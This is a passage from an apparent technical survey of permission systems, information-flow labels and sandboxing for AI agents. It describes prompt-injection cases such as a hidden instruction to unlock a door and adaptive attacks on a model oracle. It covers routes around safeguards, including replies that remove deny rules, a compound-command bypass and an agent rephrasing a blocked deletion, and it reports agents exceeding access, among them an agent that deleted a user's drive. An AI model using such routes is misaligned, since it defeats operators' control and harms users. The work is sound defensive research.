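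The ConLeash system describes each call by where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. For example, when an agent first searches for a price list, the user can allow searches of the current file or of the surrounding sales folder. If the user chooses the folder, ConLeash allows later searches there without asking, but asks again before a search of the home folder. The user can also set prohibitions that no later approval can override, such as a ban on sending files from outside the project to external recipients.

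ConLeash reduces prompts by reusing an answer for calls that carry no more risk than the one the user approved. On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of calls, it automatically allowed 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that went too far. In 50 sessions with real agents, which made 1,435 calls, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that crossed a boundary. If each detection had led to a prompt, the user would still have seen about one prompt for every five calls.

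In a study, 16 participants chose ConLeash's limited "Always allow" 3.5 times as often as the unlimited version in the comparison system, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. They therefore gave lasting permissions more often with ConLeash, but those permissions were narrower. Whether this made them safer overall depends on how well the boundaries matched what they wanted. ConLeash assumes that MCP servers are not malicious.

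### Replies that become lasting rules

An "always allow" answer changes the rules for later calls, so the right to answer prompts can include some power to change the policy. This matters because coding agents can pass prompts to security plugins, a team's approval service or an app on the user's phone instead of asking the person at the keyboard.

*When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) found that such a reply could change Claude Code's saved rules and even remove the operator's deny rules, although the documentation states that a reply cannot override them. The program did check each call against the deny rules, but once a reply had removed one, the agent could make the call it had forbidden, in that session and in later ones. The vendor's sandbox took its limits from the same rules, so it stopped blocking the call too. The settings file did not record who wrote each rule,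 so the change looked like the operator's own.

The researchers read the code of 70 tools that forward prompts to a phone, web page or chat. Five let the remote side write changes to the rules, 25 let it choose among suggested changes, and 37 let it send only a decision. The researchers could not tell what the other three allowed. One of the five was Remote Control, made by Claude Code's vendor. Only two of 2,227 plugins sent any changes to the rules.

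Fei and colleagues prove which rule changes a harness can safely accept. If the harness does not record who wrote each rule, it can accept a change only if every call the rules currently deny stays denied. This is less strict than Progent's similar test for a narrowing, because a reply may let a call that needed a prompt go ahead without one. If the harness does record each rule's author, it can also let a plugin withdraw a restriction it added itself.

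Saving a user's answer can be unsafe even when the reply contains no other change. Some harnesses save a broader permission than the one the user saw, such as permission for every command with the same first word. The saved permission cannot override a deny rule if deny rules always take priority, but it can if later rules take priority, so in that case the harness must save only the exact call. In OpenCode and Gemini CLI, a single "always" answer could allow a call that the operator had denied.

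The proposed fix adds one check at the point that all replies pass through. It preserved the operator's restrictions in every attack the researchers ran and in 20,000 random runs of a model of the settings. Until products adopt such a check, operators can keep deny rules in an administrator's centrally managed settings, which replies cannot change.

### What "always allow" means for generated code

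Suppose the clerk's agent asks to run its invoice script, and the clerk chooses "always allow". The next day the agent rewrites the script. Whether the new version may run depends on what the harness saved.

| What the approval covers | What happens after the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Every command that starts Python | The new version runs, and so does any other Python program the agent writes |
| The exact command that the clerk saw | The new version runs, because the command is the same |
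| A script with exactly these contents | The harness asks again after every change |
| Any version of the script, within set limits on files and network use | The new version runs but cannot exceed the limits |

Saving only the exact call protects an operator's deny rules but does not solve this problem, because the call contains the script's name and not its contents. Progent's comparison has the same gap. If the policy allows the agent to run a particular file, changing that file leaves A(P) unchanged, so the solver finds no expansion. The agent's authority may still have grown, because the same call could now delete records or contact an outside address.

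Checking a hash of the tool's definition before each call, as Acharya and Gupta propose, would not catch the rewrite either. As they acknowledge, the program behind a tool can change while its name, description and permitted arguments stay the same. For a script, the hash has to cover the code, as it does for build files in Eisenach and colleagues' harness. It also has to cover any other agent-made file that the script loads, because the agent could otherwise change the script's behaviour by editing that file.

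Tying approval to a script's hash works well if the agent finishes the script in September and reuses it each month. But while the agent is still correcting the script, every edit would cancel the approval, and the clerk might face ten prompts in half an hour. Most clerks cannot judge forty lines of code anyway, and would probably start approving each version without reading it.

At this stage, it is better to ask the user to approve limits. The clerk can understand a request to read the September invoices and write to a temporary folder without network access, and the approval still makes sense however often the agent rewrites the script. ConLeash's boundaries are similar, but ConLeash infers a call's effects from the tool and its arguments, which show little about what a script will do. The operating system or a container therefore has to enforce the limits while the script runs.

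A user's approval to run a script should also expire when the task ends. Otherwise, a different agent could later run the script using the old approval.

### Approval fatigue and wrong automatic grants

Some evidence supports NVIDIA's warning that people stop reading frequent prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This rate is consistent with fatigue but does not prove it, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. A better test would mix requests that users ought to refuse into ordinary work and count how many they approve.

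More direct evidence shows that automatic systems make mistakes. One approved the email draft that Claude wrote unprompted, although a draft does little harm. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where agents exceeded their authority after deliberately ambiguous requests. Li, Khabra and colleagues cite a report that Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire drive while in a mode that approved actions automatically.

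None of this compares people and automatic systems on the same requests, so it cannot show which make fewer mistakes. A tired user may approve one bad request among many, while a faulty automatic rule can approve the same bad request for every user until somebody corrects it.

The stronger designs therefore keep both people and models out of most decisions. Progent applies fixed rules to each call and asks the user only about expanding access. A user who sees a few requests for new access is more likely to notice a bad one than a user who sees every call, provided the initial policy is not already too broad. Some requests should not reach the user because they exceed limits the firm sets outside the session.

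Another way to reduce prompts is to have agents request less access. In a study of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents chose a tool with more access than necessary in over 30% of cases. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent a price for each extra permission and charging it to a limited budget for as long as the agent holds the permission. The permission expires after a set time, and the agent can give it up earlier to save budget. An agent that has to read one repository would then have a reason to choose the read-only tool, and the user would have fewer requests to consider.

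This is a proposal without experimental results. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget, so a separate component has to enforce the limits. Without that component, the clerk's agent might use its whole budget on broad access early in the task and have nothing left when it needs to send the list.

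## Mandatory access control with labels and information flow

Task grants and prompts leave many decisions to the person using the agent, and a tired user can approve a request that the firm would have refused. Mandatory access control (MAC) takes some of these decisions away from users by enforcing centrally set rules about labels, whatever a user approves. Labels can also follow information from one file to another. If the agent summarizes a payroll file, for example, a label can record that the summary contains payroll figures, which a rule that stops the agent from mailing the original file cannot do.

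### The classical rules for secrecy and integrity

The best-known secrecy rules began with *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), a mathematical model of a secure computer. Bell and LaPadula added the rule for writing in later work, and Biba published corresponding rules for integrity in 1977. SELinux, a Linux security module, instead gives every process and file a type and lists the combinations it allows.

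In the formulas below, C is how secret something is and I is how much the firm trusts it. The subject is s, the object is o, and p is a process that creates a file in directory d.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula, reading | s may read o only if C(s) ≥ C(o) | An agent at the "internal" level cannot read a "secret" payroll file |
| Bell-LaPadula, writing | s may write o only if C(o) ≥ C(s) | An agent at the "secret" level cannot write to an "internal" report |
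| Biba, reading | s may read o only if I(o) ≥ I(s) | A trusted payment program cannot read a stranger's web page |
| Biba, writing | s may write o only if I(s) ≥ I(o) | An untrusted script cannot change the trusted supplier list |
| Biba, low-water-mark version | After s reads o, I(s) becomes min(I(s), I(o)) | A trusted agent that reads the web page becomes untrusted |
| SELinux, access | p may perform an operation on o only if the policy lists it for type(p), type(o) and the class of o | A process of the agent's type may read files of the invoice type |
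| SELinux, new file | The file gets the type that a rule sets for type(p), type(d), class and, optionally, name; without a rule, it gets type(d) | A script that the agent saves in the accounts folder gets the type "agent script" |

Bell and LaPadula's writing rule stops a program that has read secret data from copying it to a place where people without clearance can read it. The rule applies regardless of why the program tries to copy the data, so it suits an agent that may be following someone else's instructions. But such controls don't cover covert channels, as Sandhu notes in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*. For example, a program could signal a secret by slowing down at agreed moments.

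Biba's strict reading rule would stop a trusted agent from opening suppliers' invoices. The low-water-mark version lets the agent open them, but it can no longer change trusted files afterwards. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for agent memory, applies this version to stored text by giving each note the lowest authority of anything that went into it.

SELinux has no order of higher and lower types, so the operator decides each combination separately. By default, a new file takes the type of its directory and not that of the process that created it, as Packt's *Keeping or ignoring contexts* explains. A script that the agent saves among the firm's own accounting scripts would therefore look like one of them. The operator can prevent this with a rule such as:

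`type_transition agent_t accounts_t : file agent_script_t;`

An SELinux rule can give the type `agent_script_t` to any file that a process of type `agent_t` creates in a directory of type `accounts_t`. The operator can then forbid the nightly payment job from executing files of that type. A similar rule can set the type of the process that starts when somebody runs a file. Gentoo Wiki's *SELinux/Tutorials/How does a process get into a certain context* uses start-up scripts as an example. With such a rule, the agent's scripts could run with fewer rights than the agent.

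A rule can also depend on the file's name, but Red Hat's *File Name Transition* warns that the name must match exactly and that the rule doesn't relabel existing files. An agent chooses its own file names, so a rule for the directory is safer than a list of names.

An SELinux type reflects which process created a file and where, but not what the process had read. So a script based on the firm's own procedure gets the same type as a script with lines from a stranger's help page.

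### SEAgent's graph of calls and messages

SEAgent, the system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses rules in the same form as SELinux's but applies them to whole chains of calls and messages. For each user request, it builds a graph whose nodes are users, agents, tools and the databases that agents search for background material. An arrow shows information passing from one node to another.

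The graph starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds an arrow to the tool and records the arguments. If the tool returns a result, SEAgent adds an arrow back to the agent. Messages between agents and results from databases add arrows in the same way.

Each tool has five attributes.

| Attribute | Values | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | Whether the tool acts on the machine, an outside service or a device such as a lock |
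| Action | Read, write, execute | What kind of operation it performs |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | How much harm the operation could do |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether its output may contain hostile text |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether its output may contain personal data |

Agents have only an integrity attribute, while databases have both integrity and privacy attributes. A policy then consists of three lines. This policy protects against agents from unverified sources.

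| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | `deny` | Block the call; the alternatives are to allow it or ask the user |
| Path | `agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B` | Information passes from agent A, through another node, to tool B |
| Rule | `A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"` | Agent A is unverified, and tool B can do more than negligible harm |

Suppose a user has installed a web-browsing agent from a third-party source. The agent has hidden instructions to have the front door unlocked before every search. The home also has a trusted agent that controls the lock.

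1. The user asks for a web search, and the graph shows an arrow from the user to the browsing agent.
2. The browsing agent asks the lock agent to open the door, which adds an arrow between the two agents.
3. The lock agent calls the unlocking tool. SEAgent adds the tool to the graph and checks the policies before the tool runs.
4. The path from the browsing agent through the lock agent to the tool fits the pattern. The browsing agent is unfiltered and the tool has high sensitivity, so SEAgent blocks the call and warns the user.

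Checking only the lock agent's permissions would have let the call through, because that agent is allowed to open the door. The graph reveals the confused deputy by showing where the request came from.

The published algorithm compares a pattern only with paths that have the same number of nodes. Applied literally, that rule would make this three-node pattern miss both a request relayed through one more agent and a direct call from the browsing agent to the tool. An implementation has to let the asterisk stand for any number of nodes, including none.

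### Rule order, the default and memory

SEAgent checks policies with more specific paths first and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, and of Progent, which blocks any call that no rule allows. If an operator overlooks a dangerous path, SEAgent allows calls that follow it, and the operator may never notice.

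Some rules are also too broad for ordinary office work. One policy that Ji and colleagues tested stops the agent from emailing anyone once highly sensitive personal data has reached it. It could stop the clerk's agent from sending the finance manager a list drawn from payment records. The policy language can restrict a rule to certain arguments, so the operator could limit this one to addresses outside the firm.

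After each round (one user request and the work that follows), SEAgent deletes both the graph and the agents' context. If it kept the graph, a web search in one round could make an unrelated request in the next look like an attack. It also deletes the context because a hostile instruction could otherwise remain there for the next round, with no record of where it came from.

A separate component, SEMemory, carries information between rounds. It stores user requests and tool results, each with its source. At the next request, a model picks the entries that the agent needs. The model can return only entry numbers, so it cannot rewrite the entries. SEAgent then puts the source of each chosen entry back into the graph.

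### Attack success and the cost to useful work

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, which confines each tool to its own compartment under a central planning model. They used AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, to test attacks, and API-Bank, a collection of 214 tool-using tasks, to test ordinary use. For the results in this table, they merged each API-Bank conversation into one request and left SEMemory off.

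| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 43–55% in the planner, 3–6% in a compartment | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70.33% | 53.95% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, two tools | 79.27% | 37.32% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, three or more tools | 63.43% | 37.25% | 67.91% |
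| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks, by number of tools | Not applicable | 5.26%, 18.31%, 5.88% | 0%, 0%, 5.13% |
| Time per task, three or more tools | 15.54 s | 64.42 s | 12.79 s |

SEAgent also stopped every other InjecAgent attack. For attacks between agents, such as the one on the door lock, Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark and relied on case studies.

The attack and false-alarm results come from different tasks. Many legitimate AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on outside text, for example by paying a bill that arrived in a file. The rule that stops outside text from leading to sensitive actions could also block these tasks, despite a low false-alarm rate on API-Bank.

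Both of SEAgent's false alarms involved Wikipedia, which the labels marked as unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest marking it as trusted in a real deployment. This would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so hostile text could then be treated as trusted.

SEMemory had mixed effects. On API-Bank's original conversations, the share of correct calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% overall, and from 74.39% to 50.00% for tasks with two tools. The agent also used about a third more tokens. On longer travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, SEAgent used 32% and 39% fewer tokens than agents that kept their whole history. Ji and colleagues did not label the tools or enforce policies in those tests, because the benchmark only simulated the tools. The savings therefore come from the shorter memory, and the tests did not measure how often the rules would have interrupted the work.

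### Agent-made tools fall outside SEAgent's assumptions

SEAgent assumes that every tool comes from a trusted development kit, and it has no label for a script that the clerk's agent has just written. The agent would start the script with a general tool for running programs, which has the same attributes for every script. If the operator rates that tool as highly sensitive, reading any unfiltered web page blocks every script for the rest of the round. If the operator rates its sensitivity as low, the rules don't apply even to a dangerous script. The graph never includes the files that the script opens.

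A file can also carry hostile text past the reset. Suppose the agent copies lines from a supplier's web page into a script, and SEAgent then deletes the graph. In the next round, the agent opens the script with a file-reading tool, whose object is "local". The rule against outside text covers only external tools, so it no longer applies. *MemLineage* (2026) closes a similar gap for agents' memories by attaching the label to the stored entry, so the label persists across sessions.

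SEAgent's labels stay fixed while the agent runs, which makes decisions predictable and easy to audit, but a wrong label remains until somebody corrects it. For the tests, a model proposed the labels and people checked them. The two agreed closely on 80 tools, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest, at 0.77, for sensitivity, which most of the rules depend on. The model rated a tool for opening web addresses as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. With the model's label, the rules for sensitive tools would never have applied to it.

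SEAgent also departs from strict MAC when a policy's goal is to ask the user. The user can answer "Always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception for that exact path. The exception takes precedence over more general rules, so it would still apply if the operator later added a general prohibition. Operators who want rules that users cannot change should use "deny" and leave out "ask".

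### Kairos labels files by what the agent has read

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor around the virtual machine the agent runs in. Tool calls, typed commands and generated scripts can affect the outside only through the same file and network channels, so the monitor can check what a script does even if nobody has labelled it.

Kairos labels content by integrity, which is either trusted or untrusted, and by confidentiality, which ranges from public to critical. The operator's policy specifies which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive, and the highest confidentiality level allowed for data sent to each destination. All other content starts as untrusted and public.

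When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the merged labels of everything the agent read before. If the agent has read items r₁ to rₙ, the labels of the new file w are:

I(w) = min(I(r₁), …, I(rₙ))

C(w) = max(C(r₁), …, C(rₙ))

The file is as untrustworthy as the least trusted item and as secret as the most secret one. Otherwise the agent could remove a label by saving the data and reading it back in a later session.

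Suppose the clerk's agent writes the extraction script after reading the firm's procedure for matching payments, which contains bank details, and a supplier's guide to its invoice format.

| File | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Matching procedure | Trusted | Sensitive |
| Supplier's guide | Untrusted | Public |
| Extraction script | Untrusted | Sensitive |

The script gets the worse of the two files' values in each column, even if the agent copied nothing from either file. In October, a purchasing agent opens the script, and the script's labels affect what that agent can do next.

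| Action in October | Kairos's decision |
|---|---|
| Send public data to an address named in the user's task | Release |
| Send data to an address that appears only in the script | Hold, because no trusted source supplied the address |
| Post the script on a public forum that the task names | Hold, because the text may include bank details |
| Delete the history of a code project, which the operator's rules forbid | Refuse |

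Only the values that control an action, such as the recipient of a message or the command to run, have to come from a trusted source. The body of an email is allowed to contain untrusted text, because otherwise the agent could never summarise a supplier's message for its user.

The labels do not stop the script from running inside the virtual machine. To keep the script out of the payment program, a firm has to add something like Biba's reading rule, which would prevent the trusted program from loading an untrusted script.

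### Holding an action until there is more evidence

Kairos can hold an action while the agent continues. A "decision oracle", which can be a person or a second model, later releases or refuses the action. Kairos saves a held file change in a separate copy that only the agent can see. It stops a held network request at the boundary and gives the agent a placeholder reply. If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a page, the decision cannot be postponed.

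The delay can reveal what an action was for. In one example, a web guide leads the agent to install a command that runs whenever the agent saves a version of a project. Many projects use such commands legitimately, so Kairos holds the change. When the command runs, it tries to send a private key to an outsider. The policy blocks this, and the oracle then discards the command as well.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues refused everything that the policy could not approve by itself, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks, about half as many as before. The labels had provided most of the protection even without strict enforcement.

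Attackers who adapted their text to the defence succeeded in 8.8% of cases on a related benchmark. On open-ended tasks, where each step depends on what the agent has just found, agents under attack completed 37.1% with Kairos and 55.5% without it.

These benchmarks simulate tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues had to translate each tool call into the events that Kairos normally observes. The benchmarks therefore test Kairos's policy and oracle, but not how well inherited labels control scripts that an agent writes, saves and runs on a real machine.

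Kairos also cannot follow a value through the model. It compares the values in an action with earlier values, ignoring only differences in spacing and capitalisation. If the agent rewrites a trusted address in another form, Kairos finds no match and holds the request. If the agent disguises a secret, Kairos may let it out. Moving a file before reading it can also remove the protection, because a sensitivity label declared for the payroll file's old location does not move with the data.

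### How labels spread until useful work stops

An inherited label can spread far beyond the file it came from. In this continuation of the example, agents share a folder, and nobody corrects any labels.

| Day | What the agent reads | What it writes | New file's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matching procedure, supplier's guide | Extraction script | Untrusted, sensitive |
| 2 | Extraction script, public price list | Summary of quotations | Untrusted, sensitive |
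| 3 | Summary of quotations, trusted budget | Purchasing plan | Untrusted, sensitive |
| 4 | Purchasing plan, public product catalogue | Order form for a supplier | Untrusted, sensitive |

One supplier's guide and one file with bank details have affected four days of work. The order form may contain only a product number and a quantity, but it is labelled as if it contained bank details. Under strict enforcement, the agent can't send the form to the supplier, and trusted programs can't use the purchasing plan.

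*APPA* (2026) proves that this decline is one-way. Its labels combine a level of trust with the set of people who may receive the data. Each time the agent reads something, the set keeps only the people who may receive both the old and the new material. Suppose the clerk, the finance manager and the auditor may receive the agent's work. The agent reads a file meant for the clerk and the manager, then one for the clerk and the personnel office. Only the clerk remains in the set, so the agent can no longer mail its list to the manager.

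In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how such labels spread among agents. In most of the experiments, each task had 20 tool calls. They marked some calls as sensitive and counted how many calls either introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. An agent that merely passed on sensitive information also acquired the label.

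With five working agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator put about 5 percentage points more calls under the label than an ideal layout with direct links. A ring of agents added about 3 points. Across nine layouts, the label spread less in those with more direct links (rank correlation −0.96). Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced the spread. So did dividing the work among more agents, although the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

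No layout stopped the spread, but this result follows partly from the simulation's assumptions, because it had no way to remove a label. The simulation also involved no language model and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks. A firm could still use the advice about layout, for example by giving one agent all the work with bank details and keeping that agent away from routine orders.

A similar separation can protect an agent's integrity label. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent reads the untrusted material and returns its result in a labelled container. The main agent can pass the container on unopened, and it loses its trusted label only if it opens the container. For example, a sub-agent could read the supplier's guide and write the extraction script. The script would still be untrusted, but the main agent could continue working with the supplier list.

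*Agent libOS* (2026) describes earlier work that reduces the spread of labels by identifying which inputs influenced a result and regenerating the result without the others. If the agent can write a working script from the matching procedure alone, the firm can label the new script trusted, because the supplier's guide was not in the model's input, though the script would remain sensitive.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) labels files that an agent writes as "agent-written", a separate category of origin, and does not let the agent run or send them merely because it wrote them. It traces where data came from by matching copied text, which can block ordinary copying and still miss text that the agent has rephrased. In tests, it denied actions in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. In another case, which used a simulated mailbox, it blocked a request to delete mail permanently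 but allowed the next attempt after the agent rewrote the request's parameters.

### Who may raise a label again

Labels only become more restrictive on their own, so someone must be able to relax them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of exception. Declassification permits a particular release of sensitive information, and endorsement lets someone treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose.

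Who can make these exceptions matters as much as the access rules, because Bell and LaPadula's two rules compare labels but don't restrict who may change them. A system could satisfy both rules without protecting any files, by marking each one as public on request and then allowing access.

An agent that wrote a file should not be able to raise the file's label. In *SPA* (2026), a model's output inherits the labels of its input, so a summary of an untrusted email remains untrusted. The same applies to actions that depend on untrusted data. If the agent pays a supplier only because an invoice says "approved", the payment inherits the invoice's low integrity, even if the account number came from a trusted list.

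In *ClawMMU*, only the owner can raise the authority of stored text. Checking ownership is not enough for files on the clerk's machine, because the clerk also counts as the owner of everything the agent writes. The clerk would have to confirm any such endorsement through a channel the agent cannot use.

Designs differ on whether a model may decide to allow an action or release data. In Kairos, a model can release any action that the policy has held, but it cannot override a rule that refuses one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a separate model that receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". *Agent libOS* lets a model block an action or pass it to someone else, but never approve one. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model can point to evidence for a release, but its explanation cannot authorise the release by itself.

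Kairos's results support both views. Letting a model decide doubled the number of completed tasks on AgentDojo, with no measurable loss of security. But the model has to read untrusted text to decide, and that text can mislead it. The successful adaptive attacks involved tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model mistook the attacker's instructions in it for the user's. A firm could let a model approve reversible actions and leave payments and disclosures to a person.

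*APPA* limits the damage from a bad decision by capping the label that each approved conversion can assign. For example, a program that checks the format of invoices might be allowed to raise a file's label to "checked" but never to "trusted". If the program raises a label by mistake, the file can pass some checks it should have failed, but not those that require the "trusted" label.

An exception can cover a single action or later ones too. When Kairos's oracle releases an action, the values in it keep their old labels, so the next action with the same values goes back to the oracle. On the open-ended benchmark, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. A lasting exception would avoid these repeated decisions, but a mistaken one would affect every later use.

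A lasting endorsement of the extraction script could cover one exact version and one purpose, such as extracting totals from invoices. Any edit would make the script untrusted again. The endorsed script would still be labeled sensitive, because a developer who can vouch for the code may have no right to release the firm's bank details.

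## Confining generated code while it runs

Even an endorsed script can do unexpected things when it runs. When the clerk's agent runs its extraction script, the harness checks a single call. It does not check whether the script then opens files, starts a text-recognition program or connects to an outside address. The check on the call itself can also fail. *Language-Based Agent Control* cites a fault reported in Claude Code in March 2026, in which the program compared only the first part of a compound command with its deny list.

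*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, including calls to tool servers, direct network connections and jobs handed to a scheduler. By its analysis, a gateway in front of the tool servers checks one of these paths, the harness's permission system checks five, and a monitor in the operating system's kernel could check at least 13. The figure for the harness is generous because the paper counts a program's operations as checked if the harness checked the call that started the program and the program ended when that call did. By that standard, the harness has checked every invoice the script opens, although it examined only the command that started the script.

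They then ran 15 fixed actions on a system with both a gateway and harness permissions. The system checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a connection directly, took effect without a policy check. The actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis is still untested.

Either the programming language or the operating system can confine an agent's program. A restricted language gives the program no way to carry out a forbidden operation, while an operating system lets the program contain any code and checks the operations it attempts.

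### CaMeL: a plan that an interpreter runs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) confines the agent by restricting the language it writes code in. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model writes a plan from the user's request in a restricted form of Python, before reading any outside text. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. An interpreter runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the extracted values in variables.

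Suppose the clerk asks the agent to query the total on a supplier's invoice. The plan might be:

```
invoice = read_file("september/0412.txt")
address = extract(invoice, "the supplier's email address")
send_mail(to=address, body="Please confirm the total of invoice 0412.")
```

If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the payment records, only the second model reads it, so the instruction cannot add a fourth line to the plan.

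Ji and colleagues count CaMeL among the protected systems that attackers can still exploit. They object that untrusted data can fill an argument of a correct plan. In the example, the invoice supplies the value of `address`, so a false address on the invoice would send the clerk's message to a stranger without changing any step of the plan.

CaMeL's interpreter addresses this by tagging every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are labels and give no right of access. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for `send_mail` could require the address to come from the clerk or the firm's supplier directory. It would deny the call in the plan above because `address` came from the invoice.

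The objection therefore applies to CaMeL's division of work between two models, but not to CaMeL with a suitable policy, which somebody has to write. With its policies switched off, CaMeL does not check the flow of data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, used only a trivial policy in its tests.

A strict policy also blocks legitimate invoices, because a supplier's real address comes from the same untrusted source as a false one. The plan would have to look up the address in the directory instead. Some arguments, such as an invoice's total, have no trusted source. The total can come only from the invoice, and a policy that accepts it does not verify that it is correct.

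*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) expresses CaMeL's design in a small formal language and proves that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. A real interpreter still has to assign the labels correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even restricted Python keeps features that make correct labelling harder, such as errors that change the order in which steps run and code that can inspect itself. It recommends using a language designed for security instead.

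Tags also have to stay attached to data when one agent passes work to another. If the first agent puts a supplier's text into its request to a second agent, the second agent's planning model may treat that text as a trusted instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* passes such values separately, as variables that keep their tags, and the interpreter keeps untrusted ones out of the receiving agent's instructions.

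### Programs that have to pass a type check

CaMeL's planning model sets the steps before it sees any data. This works for the query about one invoice, but not for a task in which the agent has to read a file to decide what to do next. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes Elba, a system that lets the agent read data and then write more code in response.

Elba uses the types of the programming language Haskell to limit what an agent's program may do. In most languages, a type describes data, such as a whole number or a piece of text. A Haskell type also states what effects a program may have, such as reading files or using the network. The developer specifies the type that the agent's program must have and the functions it may use. The model writes the program, and a type checker examines the whole program before any of it runs. If the program has the wrong type, the model receives the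 error message and tries again.

One of the paper's examples limits a program to one folder. It can be adapted to the clerk's task by giving the agent a value called `september`, a capability for the folder of September invoices. The operator `//` narrows the capability to a single file, and `findTotal` is a function that the agent has written. Elba accepts this program:

```
do text <- readRIO (september // "0412.txt")
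   writeRIO (september // "0412-total.txt") (findTotal text)
```

It refuses this one:

```
do text <- readRIO "/accounts/payroll.txt"
   writeRIO (september // "0412-total.txt") text
```

The second program passes text to `readRIO`, which accepts only a capability, so the type checker rejects the program before it runs. The agent cannot make a capability from text because the library hides the way to create one.

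Type checking cannot catch everything before a program runs. The agent might apply `//` to a file name that leads outside the September folder, for example through a link. The program has the correct type, so it starts, but `//` follows the link at run time and rejects any result outside the folder. Elba also checks labels at run time. If a program has read a page from an untrusted website, it gets an error if it later tries to write to a trusted destination.

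A running program can request more code from the model. The new code must fit the type required at that point, so a sub-agent can never have more effects than its parent. The paper proves that any property Haskell's types guarantee for ordinary programs also holds for programs that call agents in this way. The proof assumes that programs cannot bypass the type system. Standard Haskell has a few ways to do this, so Elba has to use a safer subset that excludes them.

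*LACUNA* (2026) applies a similar check to code that a model writes in Scala. It compares the code with the variables and types of the surrounding program before any of it runs.

Types can also control where data comes from. In one experiment, agents compiled bibliographies. Elba accepted an entry only if it had a type that could be created by a function that fetches records from DBLP, a computer science database. None of Elba's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, while an ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong.

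### What the language-based systems achieve and cost

The researchers compared Elba and CaMeL on the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, using four models released in 2026. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four models.

| Tasks completed | Elba | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, policies on (of 21) | 8–10 | 4–6 |
| No attack, policies off (of 21) | 14–18 | 13–17 |
| Direct injected instructions, policies on (of 105) | 43–52 | 23–30 |
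| Direct injected instructions, policies off (of 105) | 78–93 | 56–82 |

Without attacks, turning the policies on reduced total completed tasks across the four models by 42% for Elba and 67% for CaMeL. Elba's advantage may come partly from its policies rather than its types, because the two systems enforced different rules.

Elba and CaMeL both resisted every attack, even with their policies off, because the models did not follow the injected instructions. This test therefore could not show whether the policies protect anything. In a harder test, which did not include CaMeL, the researchers forced Elba's sub-agents to follow the injected instructions. Without policies, 16% to 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks.

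Elba took about three times as long as CaMeL, which was already slow in the tests of ToolFence. Elba takes longer mainly because it calls the model again when new data requires new code. Type errors added little time, since the model needed a retry only about once in every eight runs.

Both systems control only code in their own language. If the agent's tools include an outside program, such as the one that recognises text in scanned invoices, the interpreter or type checker can control whether that program starts and with what arguments, but not which files it opens afterwards. The same limit applies to the forty-line extraction script if the agent writes it in ordinary Python and runs it through a general tool.

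### ActPlane: rules that follow a process

The container that Bühler and colleagues built for MCP servers uses the operating system to set fixed limits for a whole server. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, use the Linux kernel to enforce rules about particular actions. A rule to protect the firm's payroll could look like this:
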